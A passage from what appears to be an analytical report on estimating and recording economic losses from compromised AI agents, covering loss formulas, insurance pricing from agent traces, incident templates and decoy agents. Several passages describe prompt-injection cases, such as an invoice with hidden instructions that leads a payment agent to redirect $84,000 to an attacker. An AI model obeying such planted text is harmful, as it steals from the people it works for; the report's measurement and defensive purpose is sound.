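A company that ignores other people's losses may reject a worthwhile safeguard, like the $30,000 one in the earlier example. To see how much security would be enough, suppose the company can improve an agent's security in steps that each cost $10,000 a year.

| Step | Reduction in the company's losses | Reduction in other people's losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
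| 1 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| 3 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The company will stop after step 2, because step 3 would cost more than it would save the company. Step 3 is worthwhile once other people's losses are counted, but step 4 is not worthwhile even then. Losses to others therefore justify more security than companies would choose, but not every possible measure.

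Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result with a mathematical model of firms whose agents can spread an attack to one another. In the model, each firm spends too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the harm can spread. The numbers are illustrative, so the model offers a reason why firms would underspend but not an estimate of how much. Both researchers work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

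Vendors may have even less reason to spend on security. A vendor can often protect all its customers with a single change, but Xu and colleagues note that AI providers commonly use contracts to disclaim responsibility for losses from a failure. US courts usually hold the attacked company liable, according to Surnow, and SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software.

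Reputation gives vendors and owners some incentive to prevent attacks. Companies hit by NotPetya lost some customers, and their share prices fell by about 5% after they disclosed the damage. But customers can punish a careless firm only if they can tell which one it was. When a shopping agent pays a fraudster, the customer may blame the bank, the shop or themselves.

The same problem can also lead vendors to add too many security measures that burden users and protect them poorly. Herley complained that experts treat users' time as free, and a vendor is similarly tempted to make its agent ask for approval at every step. The requests cost the vendor almost nothing and make the user responsible for whatever happens. Many users eventually stop reading them. In Anthropic's data, new users of its coding agent let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40%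 among users who had completed 750 sessions.

### Accurate reports, incomplete total

If a researcher had asked every British firm whether it was attacked in September 2025 and how much it lost, JLR would have reported a loss of £260 million, while its suppliers would have reported no attack. These accurate answers would put the total for the attack at £260 million, compared with the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate of £1.9 billion. Even if the true cost were only half that estimate, the survey would miss almost three-quarters of it.

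A survey about compromised agents would have the same gaps. The bakery would have nothing to report, because the hijacked agent belonged to the haulage company. A person whose data leaked might report fraud to the police without knowing an agent was involved. Firms that pay people to review their agents' actions would report no loss if the review worked, and firms too worried to use agents would not be in the survey.

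Researchers could find some of the missing costs by also asking firms what they lost when someone attacked a customer or supplier. They would then need to ask whether firms gained anything from attacks on competitors. Otherwise, they would count the higher prices that film buyers paid but not the $53,000 that the other film makers gained.

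## From recorded incidents to a total

Because no list of incidents is complete, estimators usually calculate a total from three numbers:

total loss = exposure × incident rate × mean loss

If 200,000 firms use AI agents, 2% of them have an agent compromised each year, and the mean loss is $50,000, the total is 200,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $200 million. The exposure and the rate must use the same unit. If those firms run a million agents between them, multiplying the number of agents by the rate per firm would make the total five times too high.

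Averages also understate the total when attackers concentrate on the firms with the most to lose. Suppose 1,000 of the firms are heavy users with a 10% rate and losses of $2 million each, while the other 199,000 have a 1% rate and losses of $20,000 each. Calculating the two groups separately gives a total of about $240 million, while first averaging the rates and potential losses across all firms gives about $62 million.

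Nagaraj and Lee adapt a similar formula from banking. Banks multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount owed. For an agent, the three factors become the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", meaning how much it can affect.

Some formulas of this kind produce a score rather than an amount of money. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) multiplies five factors, such as the frequency and severity of a threat, and divides by the strength of the defences. Its score for a warehouse robot is 2,563,283, which could easily be mistaken for a sum in dollars. The paper cautions that the scores have no monetary unit and are only for comparing risks.

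### Why the mean is so fragile

The mean loss is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. Analysts often describe cyber losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Two numbers define it: the median and σ (sigma), which measures how widely the losses spread. The mean is:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The table shows what happens to a median loss of $20,000 as σ rises.

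| σ | Range of the middle 68% of losses | Mean loss | Share of the total from the costliest 1% of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,700 to $148,000 | $148,000 | 37% |
| 2.5 | $1,600 to $244,000 | $455,000 | 57% |
| 3 | $1,000 to $402,000 | $1.8 million | 75% |

Raising σ from 2.5 to 3 quadruples the mean cost of an incident but leaves the median unchanged. At σ = 2.5, only about 11% of incidents cost more than the mean, so an investigator who looked at a few typical cases would have little idea what the mean was.

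Estimating σ accurately takes a lot of data. With 50 verified losses and a true σ of 2.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 3. Even if the median were known exactly, the mean could then be anywhere from $148,000 to $1.8 million. Averaging the 50 losses directly doesn't solve the problem, because a small sample usually misses the largest losses, as in surveys.

The Pareto distribution that Florêncio and Herley used can be even worse than the lognormal, because its mean is infinite if α is 2 or less. No firm can lose an infinite amount, but the average would keep jumping as larger losses occurred, and past data would be little help in predicting where it would settle.

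### What studies of cyber losses found

Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND, found that a breach typically cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year, and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the company's annual revenue (RAND, *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses*, 2016). Romanosky argued that companies were therefore behaving sensibly when they didn't change their strategy after an attack.

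eWeek's *RAND insurance payout study hints at smaller average data breaches* described the $200,000 as a median and contrasted it with $5.5 million from the Ponemon Institute and $150 million from Deloitte, which included costs such as lost customers and damage to a brand. These figures conflict less than they appear to. A lognormal distribution with a median of $200,000 and a σ of 2.5 has a mean of about $4.6 million, so much of the gap between Romanosky and Ponemon could come from comparing a median with a mean. Deloitte's figure is too large for that explanation.

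The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, found that recorded losses fitted a lognormal distribution well. Its *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020) examined the largest incidents and found a median loss of $47 million, more than 200 times Romanosky's figure for a typical breach. Just over a quarter of these incidents cost more than $100 million, and five cost at least $1 billion. A firm's size is a poor guide to its worst possible loss, since losses ranged from less than 0.1% of a firm's annual revenue to nearly 100 times its annual revenue.

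Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed studies of cyber harm in *SoK*, sorting them by what each measured. They found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses were exceptional, and that share prices were falling less after incidents than they once had. If losses from agents are similar, insurers could apply the methods they already use for other uneven losses, such as fire losses.

Woods and Böhme also found that simple statistical comparisons can make more security appear to cause more harm. A firm with a lot to steal may both attract more attacks and buy more protection. Comparing incident rates at firms with and without monitored agents could lead to the same mistake, especially since firms that monitor their agents also notice more of their incidents.

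### KPMG's £14.7 billion

The British government commissioned KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025), which uses the standard formula and puts the annual cost to UK businesses at £14.7 billion, about 0.5% of GDP. The estimate covers "significant" attacks, meaning successful ones that cost at least £500, and leaves out routine spending on cyber defence.

| Firm size | Firms | Share attacked in a year | Firms attacked | Average cost | Total |
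|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (0–9 staff) | 2,428,740 | 2.9% | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7bn |
| Small (10–49) | 241,165 | 4.3% | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5bn |
| Medium (50–249) | 43,580 | 6.6% | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6bn |
| Large (250 or more) | 11,285 | 10.9% | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9bn |
| All | 2,724,770 | 3.1% | 84,708 | | £14.7bn |

KPMG took the number of firms from official statistics and the rates from a government survey, in which some size groups had fewer than 30 relevant answers. The costs came from Cyentia's 2022 report, which drew on about 77,000 incidents, of which only 1,800 had a recorded cost. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations in that report were American. KPMG argued that costs in the UK and the US should be similar, and confidential data on attacks against English state schools roughly matched its figure for education. Cyentia's database has since grown to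 over 150,000 incidents, according to Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025), but it still relies on public sources such as company filings and lawsuits.

The rates and the costs describe different kinds of attack. The rates come from a survey that counts any attack that did some harm and cost more than £500, while the costs come from lawsuits and company filings, which cover only fairly serious attacks. Under KPMG's method, a hairdresser who spends £600 on removing a virus adds £152,766 to the national total. That is almost a quarter of the annual turnover of the largest firms in Cyentia's micro group. In the government survey, the median cost of a firm's most disruptive harmful attack was £500. KPMG had good reason to think the survey's costs were too low, but the micro firms that account for 73% of its total probably lost much less than KPMG assumed.

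The total is also too low because KPMG's "average" loss is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n losses. KPMG chose it because a few huge losses would make the ordinary mean a poor description of most attacks. It is a sensible measure of a typical attack, but multiplying it by the number of attacks understates the total. For example, losses of £1,000, £100,000 and £10 million have a geometric mean of £100,000. Multiplying that by three gives £300,000, but the losses add up to £10.1 million.

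KPMG also published the cost that only 5% of attacks exceeded in each industry, which makes it possible to estimate σ. In a lognormal distribution, the geometric mean equals the median, so:

σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ geometric mean) ÷ 1.645

For healthcare, the 95th percentile is £9 million and the geometric mean is £149,284, which gives a σ of about 2.5. It is 3.2 for finance and 3.8 for transport. Every industry except mining falls between 2.1 and 3.8.

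Converting each geometric mean into an ordinary mean would not fix the total. At σ = 2.5, it would multiply the £14.7 billion by almost 23 and give about £335 billion, or 11% of GDP, which is not credible. The result is probably so high because the costs in Cyentia's data are far above those of the 84,708 attacks in the calculation. Using geometric means therefore makes the total too low, while using Cyentia's costs makes it too high, and nobody knows how nearly the two errors cancel.

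The result also depends heavily on where the rate comes from. Cyentia's lower estimates for American firms imply annual rates of roughly 0.2% for micro firms, 0.8% for small, 1.6% for medium and 5% for large. With these rates and the same costs, the UK total would be about £1.8 billion.

KPMG described its total as indicative only but published it as a single figure. Losses in an individual year can differ greatly from that figure, as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the carmaker itself lost at least £950 million, which is more than KPMG's annual total for all 11,285 large firms.

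The £14.7 billion estimate appeared in November 2025 alongside others. DSIT's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025), the government's summary, put the theft of intellectual property at between £1 billion and £8.5 billion in 2024. Detica's estimate of the same crime for 2011 was £9.2 billion, just above that range, but it was only a single figure. The government told readers not to add the reports' figures together.

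Others dropped some of the caution when they repeated the number, as had happened with Detica's. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* described £14.7 billion as the annual cost of "malicious cyber incidents", but Cyentia's cost data also include accidental disclosures and system failures, which account for 7% of the recorded costs.

### When one flaw reaches many agents

The standard formula gives the losses in an average year. How bad a year can get depends on whether losses happen independently. If they do, pooling many policies makes the average loss per policy predictable. But three companies supply the models behind most agents, as Trout and colleagues warned, and one flaw in a shared model could affect thousands of firms at once.

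Xu and colleagues calculate how much risk remains however many policies an insurer sells. Let q be the probability that a shared flaw strikes in a given year, m₀ the mean loss per policy in an ordinary year, and m₁ the mean loss in a year when the flaw strikes. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

If q is 1% and the flaw adds $1 million to the mean loss, the limit is 0.01 × 0.99 × ($1 million)². The standard deviation is the square root of this, about $99,500. The table assumes that individual losses also vary independently, with a standard deviation of $1 million.

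| Policies | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $141,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 | $99,500 |

Pooling evens out the independent losses because bad luck at one firm tends to offset good luck at another. It can't do this for losses from the shared flaw, which affects every firm in the same year or none of them.

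For an insurer with 10,000 policies, the flaw would add $10 billion in claims. With a 1% chance of this each year, the average annual cost is $10,000 per policy. Charging exactly that would bring in $100 million a year, so the insurer would need a century to collect enough. There is a 95% chance that five years pass without such an event, and the insurer would then see no extra cost in its past claims.

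Using several models reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the firms were split equally among three models with unrelated flaws, the lower limit on the standard deviation would fall from $99,500 to about $57,400. Some attacks would work on more than one model, though not necessarily on all. In Zscaler's tests, the same planted text led four of 26 models to pay a fake licence fee.

Cloud computing is a rough precedent. *The drivers of cyber risk*, a study of more than 100,000 cyber events, found that companies using cloud services had lower costs, especially from small incidents. It also found higher costs when an incident hit several organisations at once, and concluded that dependence on a few large cloud providers would probably make extreme losses more likely. A widely used AI model could likewise reduce the cost of small incidents while making extreme losses more likely, if its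 developer fixes everyday flaws better than most customers could.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove the shared risk and that regulators should instead limit dependence on any one model. This depends on their assumption that review cannot stop an irreversible action. That seems right for an alert that arrives after a payment, but a bank that holds the payment until someone approves it can still prevent the loss. How much the shared risk matters is also uncertain. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, rare shared failures contributed less to insurer bankruptcies than premiums set too low to cover ordinary large losses. The probabilities in both papers are assumptions, since no one has observed enough shared failures to estimate them.

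### Estimating losses from traces

An average across all firms is of little use to an insurer pricing one company's agent. Xu and colleagues propose a method called trace-economic underwriting, which estimates the expected loss from each task an agent performs. It uses the value of what the agent could damage, the terms of the insurance policy, and the agent's trace. It applies only to agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because an insurer could not otherwise find comparable histories.

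The calculation has three stages:

1. Software sorts every action in the trace into a category, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It follows fixed rules, so an auditor can check each decision.
2. Each action receives a risk score based on how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it. The method multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.8 for sending an email, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. Reading a file therefore adds no risk. The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action's score plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions.
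3. A formula converts R into a probability of loss. Multiplying that by the likely size of the loss gives the expected loss, and further adjustments for the deductible, the policy limit and the strength of the evidence give the expected claim.

In their worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a company's live customer database. Of its ten actions, eight only read or test something and score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and converting the database without a trial run scores 0.621. The average is 0.070, so:

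- Trace score: 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290
- Probability of loss: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × 0.290)) = 22.1%
- Expected loss: 22.1% × $29,200 at stake = $6,453

The premium would be $12,324, almost twice the expected loss, mainly because the insurer also charges for the risk of an unusually large one.

The example treats the riskiest action as the riskiest fifth, although a fifth of ten actions is two. Averaging the top two scores would cut the probability to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. An insurer could defend either choice, and the trace alone isn't enough to tell which is more accurate.

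### How far the tests support the method

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, and pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. In a real market, the low-risk customers would leave, and the price for everyone else would rise.

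The $569 is much weaker evidence about real losses. The simulator gave each task a hidden probability of failure, generated the trace from that probability with some random noise, and calculated the "true" expected loss from the same probability. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a number the simulator built into the traces, but not that real traces contain the same information.

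Results were weaker on 5,000 real records of coding agents' work. The calibrated risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a neural network and 50% for guessing. A failed coding task also doesn't necessarily cause a financial loss, since a programmer may discard the work.

Xu and colleagues audited 300 coding traces, including all 117 that the method rated high-risk. An expert reviewed suggested labels for these traces and accepted 295 unchanged, though seeing the suggestions first may have made the reviewer more likely to accept them. The reviewed risk category matched the one from the fixed rules in 92.7% of cases, but the explanation of the loss was rated a full "yes" in only 53.7% and "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit supports the labels but does not confirm the dollar amounts.

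In a test of selective review on 1,000 coding traces, the method selected 18.8% of the tasks for review and reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses to $3,069. Reviewing every task that used a dangerous type of tool meant checking 25.7% of the tasks and left that average at $5,018.

The fixed rules behind these figures probably understate the largest losses. Xu and colleagues checked the scale of their assumptions against 31 public cases, ranging from an $812 dispute over an airline chatbot to a projected $2.3 billion cost for the attack on Change Healthcare. Yet they assumed a σ of 1 for coding and 1.5 for financial work, well below the values KPMG's figures imply. Their model's mean financial loss is $501,000, but it would be about $14.7 million with the same median and a σ of 3.

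Verizon had about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims to study, roughly 38,000 of them with recorded payments. For agents, there is no comparable history of claims that insurers have investigated and settled. Without one, nobody can check whether tasks with a predicted 22% chance of loss cause a loss 22% of the time, whether those losses average $29,200, or whether insurers would accept the trace as proof of the cause.

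The method is also a poor fit for compromised agents. Xu and colleagues recommend excluding losses from prompt injection from coverage unless the customer had followed specified safeguards, partly because the cause is hard to prove. Claims under such policies would mostly concern accidents, so even a long claims history would provide little evidence about attacks.

### An illustrative total

The inputs below are invented, but the width of each range reflects the evidence. The rates resemble those that the survey examples produced from a true rate of 2%. The values of σ run from just below the lowest value for any of KPMG's industries to about the middle of the industries' range. The central values give 4,000 incidents a year with a mean loss of $455,000, for a total of about $1.8 billion a year. Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their central values.

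| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using agents | 150,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | $1.4bn to $2.7bn |
| Share compromised in a year | 0.7% | 2% | 6% | $0.6bn to $5.5bn |
| Median loss | $10,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $0.9bn to $3.6bn |
| σ | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | $0.6bn to $7.2bn |

The total ranges from $78 million with all four inputs at their low values to $65 billion with all four at their high values. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, the 90% range for the total is roughly $0.4 billion to $14 billion.

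The spread of losses, σ, affects the total most, changing it by a factor of 12. The incident rate comes next, changing it by a factor of almost nine. The top of the total's 90% range is now 38 times the bottom. Knowing σ exactly would reduce that ratio to about 14, but knowing the exact number of firms would barely reduce it.

These are long-run averages, and losses in a single year could be quite different. One theft as large as the $6.3 billion taken from Binance in October 2026 would be more than three times the central total. A shared flaw that compromised a tenth of the firms at the same mean loss would cost $9.1 billion, but a 1% chance of this each year would add only $91 million to the average.

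Firm limits on what agents can do would make the total smaller and easier to estimate. If no incident could cost more than $1 million, the mean loss would be about $97,000 at σ = 2, $138,000 at σ = 2.5 and $177,000 at σ = 3. The central total would fall to about $0.55 billion, with a range of only $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion across these values of σ, and the incident rate would become the most important input. A spending limit alone wouldn't cap losses at $1 million, because an agent that can't send more than $1,000 may still be able to delete a database worth millions.

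## What to record about incidents and about agents in use

The illustrative total covered such a wide range mainly because nobody knows how often attackers compromise agents or how unevenly the losses are spread. Narrowing the range requires a record of each incident in a common format and regular figures on how much people use agents.

In *Exposure Measures for Pricing and Analyzing the Risks in Cyber Insurance*, Bean (2020) points out that when companies record ordinary cyber incidents, they often leave out the cause or the size of the loss, and that different people record the same event differently. A common form helps with both problems, but it does little about companies that don't report incidents or haven't noticed them, so the figures also need outside checks.

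### A completed record

Suppose a property company uses an agent to pay its contractors. On 3 March, the agent reads an emailed invoice with hidden instructions to replace a roofing firm's bank details with the attacker's. The agent makes the change, then pays two genuine invoices from the roofer, $60,000 on 5 March and $24,000 on 12 March, into the attacker's account. On 20 March the roofer asks where its money is. The bank gets the second payment back, and the company still has to pay the roofer.

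| Item | Entry | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | PAY-0417, which the bank, insurer and police also use | Counting one theft several times |
| Status | Confirmed | Mixing suspicions and failed attempts with losses |
| Dates | Compromise 3 March, first loss 5 March, discovery 20 March, last revision 30 June | Mistaking the discovery of old attacks for a new wave |
| Route of compromise | Prompt injection in an emailed invoice | Filing the case as ordinary invoice fraud |
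| Hijacked, misdirected, at fault or unknown | Hijacked | Mixing attacks with accidents |
| Agent and model | Product names and exact versions | Missing a flaw that many agents share |
| Permissions | Read email, edit supplier records, pay up to $75,000 per invoice without approval | Blaming the model for damage that broad access made possible |
| Trace | Company holds the full trace, redacted copy attached | Guessing at the cause |
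| Money taken | $84,000 | Mixing gross and net losses |
| Recovered from the attacker | $24,000 | Counting returned money as lost |
| Insurance payment | $40,000 | Counting the same loss at the company and the insurer |
| Staff time | 120 hours, worth $6,000 | Omitting costs for which nobody sends a bill |
| Outside investigators | $9,000 | Omitting the cost of the response |
| Losses to third parties | $1,000 in loan interest that the roofer paid while waiting | Stopping the count at the attacked company |
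| Without the compromise | 10% chance of the same loss, range 0% to 45%. Evidence: staff had acted on one of ten earlier fake requests to change bank details | Attributing the whole loss to the agent |

Recording the sums separately lets readers use the ones they need. The attacker kept $60,000, which is the criminal revenue. The insurer paid $40,000. The company lost $75,000 before insurance ($60,000 + $6,000 + $9,000) and $35,000 after it. Adding the roofer's $1,000 to the company's loss before insurance brings the direct losses to $76,000.

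Banks already separate some of these sums. SAMA, Saudi Arabia's central bank, requires banks to report loss data both gross and after recoveries. The Financial Stability Board's FIRE format for reporting incidents at financial firms instead uses six levels of financial impact, from "None" to "Severe", according to *Annexes J–M*, part of an unofficial guide. A firm can give a rating quickly in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the sum, but an estimator can't add ratings together to get a total. The firm should replace the rating with an amount as soon as it has one.

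The final entry is a judgement, so it needs a range and the evidence behind it. If the attacker would otherwise have sent a fake request to the company's staff, the staff's record on ten earlier requests suggests a 10% chance of success, which makes the attributable loss 90% of $76,000, or $68,400. Such a small sample is consistent with a true chance anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, which puts the attributable loss between $41,800 and $76,000. Someone who disagrees with the 10% can substitute another figure without investigating the theft again.

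The trace matters because the payments alone look like a clerical error, and the attack is visible only in the text of the invoice. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping everything the agent read and wrote, along with the state of its tools before and after. In this case, that would include the old and new bank details. They illustrate the need with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could extract confidential data. It is unclear from the public notices whether Copilot failed to recognise that the hidden commands came from outside or recognised this and followed them anyway, and these faults may need different fixes.

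### Measuring how much agents are used

Bean judges measures of exposure by whether they are easy to calculate, possible to audit, closely related to losses, stable over the period of an insurance policy, and lawful to share. No single measure of agent use does well on all five, so an estimator needs several.

The number of agents in use depends on how one counts them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computers. One is a snapshot of nearly 20,000 servers, and the other is the total of 152,137 that appeared over 362 days. The gap could be even wider for agents, since some exist only for minutes. The average number running on a given day would be a more stable measure.

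The number of tasks run is a better guide to how often an attacker gets a chance, but it gives the same weight to checking a calendar and paying an invoice. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a single action, such as writing to a file, can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Companies should therefore count tasks by type, with separate figures for those that move money, change records or send messages outside the company.

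The money and records an agent can access are the best indicator of how large a loss could be. The property company's agent could pay no more than $75,000 per invoice, but nothing limited the number of invoices. If the account held $2 million, the agent could have paid out all of it, even if its payments normally totaled $100,000 a month. Companies should report both the balance an agent can access and the amount it normally pays out each month.

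Records need to include the share of agents' actions that a human reviews, because a change in that share can look like a change in the agents. Suppose attackers succeed once per million reviewed tasks and ten times per million unreviewed ones. If a company reviews 80% of tasks, attackers succeed 2.8 times per million tasks overall. If it cuts review to 40%, the rate rises to 6.4, even though the risk for each kind of task is the same.

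### Two years of rising incidents

While agent use is growing, the number of incidents will probably rise even if each agent becomes safer. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in use | 100,000 | 300,000 | +200% |
| Tasks run | 50 million | 400 million | +700% |
| Money agents moved | $2 billion | $10 billion | +400% |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 500 | +150% |
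| Reported losses | $10 million | $40 million | +300% |
| Incidents per 1,000 agents | 2.0 | 1.7 | −17% |
| Incidents per million tasks | 4.0 | 1.25 | −69% |
| Losses per $1,000 moved | $5 | $4 | −20% |
| Losses per agent | $100 | $133 | +33% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that losses had quadrupled. A company deciding whether to let an agent pay its bills would care more that the loss per $1,000 had fallen by a fifth. An insurer that charges a fixed price per agent would have to raise that price by a third, because each agent now does more.

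Better detection could also explain much of the increase. If owners noticed 20% of compromises in the first year and 40% in the second, the true number rose by 25%, from 1,000 to 1,250, rather than by 150%.

Trout and colleagues tried to calculate such a rate for advanced AI in general. They combined four data series on incidents, including press reports and lawsuits, into one index, and five on usage, such as ChatGPT's weekly users and companies' spending on AI models, into another. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When they left out any one series, the fall was between 69% and 89%.

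The choice of data series matters more than that range suggests. Press-reported incidents fell by 91% relative to companies' spending over the two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions and reports fell by only about 12% relative to the messages its users sent, though over a single year. Trout and colleagues also had to exclude a bulk clean-up of shared links that made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024.

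They acknowledge that the incident index is a weak measure, that journalists probably report a shrinking share of incidents, and that the ratio doesn't show the absolute level of risk. The series also mostly cover consumer use, and the incidents include banned accounts and lawsuits over generative AI. The fall in the ratio is decent evidence that usage has grown faster than reported incidents, but it is almost no evidence about compromised agents.

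### Auditing the largest losses

An independent audit of the few largest incidents can check most of the reported losses. If the ten largest incidents in the second year accounted for $24 million of the $40 million, and an auditor found that their owners had overstated those losses by a third, the total would fall to $34 million. Auditing ten incidents at random would check only $800,000 on average.

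The auditor should compare the sums with bank statements and the insurer's file, and read the trace. The auditor should also decide what would have happened without the compromise before seeing the owner's answer, which could otherwise influence the decision.

An audit can also establish whether a loss belongs in the total. Logs of Binance's internal AI tool might show whether the attackers hijacked an agent, which would determine whether an estimator includes the $6.3 billion. But estimators can't learn about unreported incidents by auditing reported ones.

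### Searching traces for compromises nobody noticed

Reviewers who read a simple random sample of traces would find almost no unnoticed compromises, because compromises are so rare. In the example's second year, attackers compromised agents 1,250 times in 400 million tasks, or about three times per million, so a sample of 10,000 traces would most likely contain none. Finding none would be only weak evidence of safety, since it would still be consistent with up to 120,000 compromises that year at 95% confidence.

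Sampling the tasks in which an attacker could profit would be much more productive. Suppose one million of the tasks changed the destination of a payment, and these included half of the compromises. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about six compromises. Each sampled trace represents 100 tasks, so finding six would give an estimate of 600 compromises among the million tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 1,300. At ten minutes per trace and $60 an hour, the search would cost $100,000.

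Reviewers will miss some compromises. The organiser can measure how many by slipping 20 traces of staged attacks into the sample. If the reviewers find 15 of them, they probably find about three-quarters of similar real attacks, so the estimate of 600 should rise to 800.

This correction works only for attacks that leave signs in a trace. When an agent buys from a convincing copy of a supplier's website, its trace shows a search, a choice and a payment, just as it would for a legitimate purchase, so the reviewer has to check whether the website belonged to the real supplier. The agent's written reasoning may not help either. Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to the action.

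### Decoy agents

A decoy agent has fake accounts and no real work, so anyone who tries to give it orders is probably an attacker or a researcher. Decoys can measure how often agents encounter attacks, including failed attacks that no victim would report.

Elzer and colleagues ran a simpler kind of decoy, a fake Ollama server. They placed two copies in a commercial data centre and two on a university network for 84 days in the summer of 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs searching for servers and listing the models on them. Some were attacks, including prompt injections and attempts to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

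The number of attacks depends heavily on whether one counts requests or addresses. The average address made 104 requests, but the median was two or three, depending on the version of the decoy. One address made 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total. Addresses are the better unit, but one attacker can use many of them. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four decoys, so a single decoy would have given a very incomplete record.

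The fake servers had no AI model behind them, so the study can't show how many of the attempts would have worked. A decoy built on the same model and safeguards as a real agent could also measure how many attempts succeed. Decoys can't measure losses, because they hold nothing of value. They may also miss the most careful attackers. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes research in which attacking agents could skip computers they had identified as likely decoys.

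Decoys that browse the web would need to read a great many pages. At the rates that Khodayari and colleagues found, a hundred decoys that each read 1,000 pages a day would encounter about 290 pages with planted instructions a year, but only about one attempt to extract secrets every four years. Decoy email agents would probably be more useful, because attackers can write to them directly.

### What existing templates leave out

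*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, lists 29 items for incident reports. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. A report on the property company's theft could satisfy all seven without giving a date or a sum of money. It is understandable that a framework that also has to cover injuries and discrimination doesn't require these, but this makes the reports a poor basis for calculating total losses.

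VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing) is an older scheme that Verizon developed for security incidents of all kinds. It describes who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and how. Trout and colleagues have also published a preliminary list of fields for a database that insurers would share.

| Item | OECD framework | VERIS | Trout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
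| Identifier | None | Incident and campaign numbers | Incident number |
| Dates | One, optional | Start date, and time to compromise, discovery and containment | Start and end |
| Route of compromise | Free text | Detailed lists of methods | Root causes, if known |
| Permissions | Level of autonomy only | None | None |
| Trace | Possible as supporting material | None | Tool logs and redacted transcripts |
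| Money | One optional item on the amount of harm | Types of loss and estimated size | Estimated losses |
| Third parties | Types of people and bodies affected | Number of secondary victims | Parties affected |
| Without the compromise | None | None | None |
| Exposure | Breadth of deployment | Victim's staff numbers and revenue | None |

VERIS is the best starting point for estimating losses. According to Infosec Institute, the VERIS impact section covers the type of loss, its estimated size and its effect on the whole organisation. Version 1.3.6, defined in *vcdb-merged.json*, also distinguishes confirmed incidents from suspected ones, near misses and false alarms. Its list of hacking methods includes stolen credentials but not prompt injection, which would be easy to add.

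A harder problem is that VERIS doesn't record the order of events. Bean explains that an entry may show that an incident involved both malicious software and a server without showing that the software was on the server. In the property company's case, the order links the invoice to the theft, because the agent changed the bank details before paying. Verizon has said it is considering adding sequences in version 2.0.

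Data collected with a good template can still be sparse and skewed. The public database that uses VERIS had fewer than 8,000 incidents for 2010 to 2018, according to Bean. Most dated from 2012 and 2013, and healthcare was overrepresented because many entries came from the US health department. By 2026, Xu and colleagues could use 10,037 incidents from it, which is still few for a worldwide database.

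None of the three templates includes a judgement of what would have happened without the compromise. The OECD framework comes closest by letting the person reporting choose between "direct cause" and "contributing factor". That choice would not help much in the property company's case, where the agent was the direct cause but the attacker might have fooled a clerk instead.

### The cost of collection and the privacy of traces

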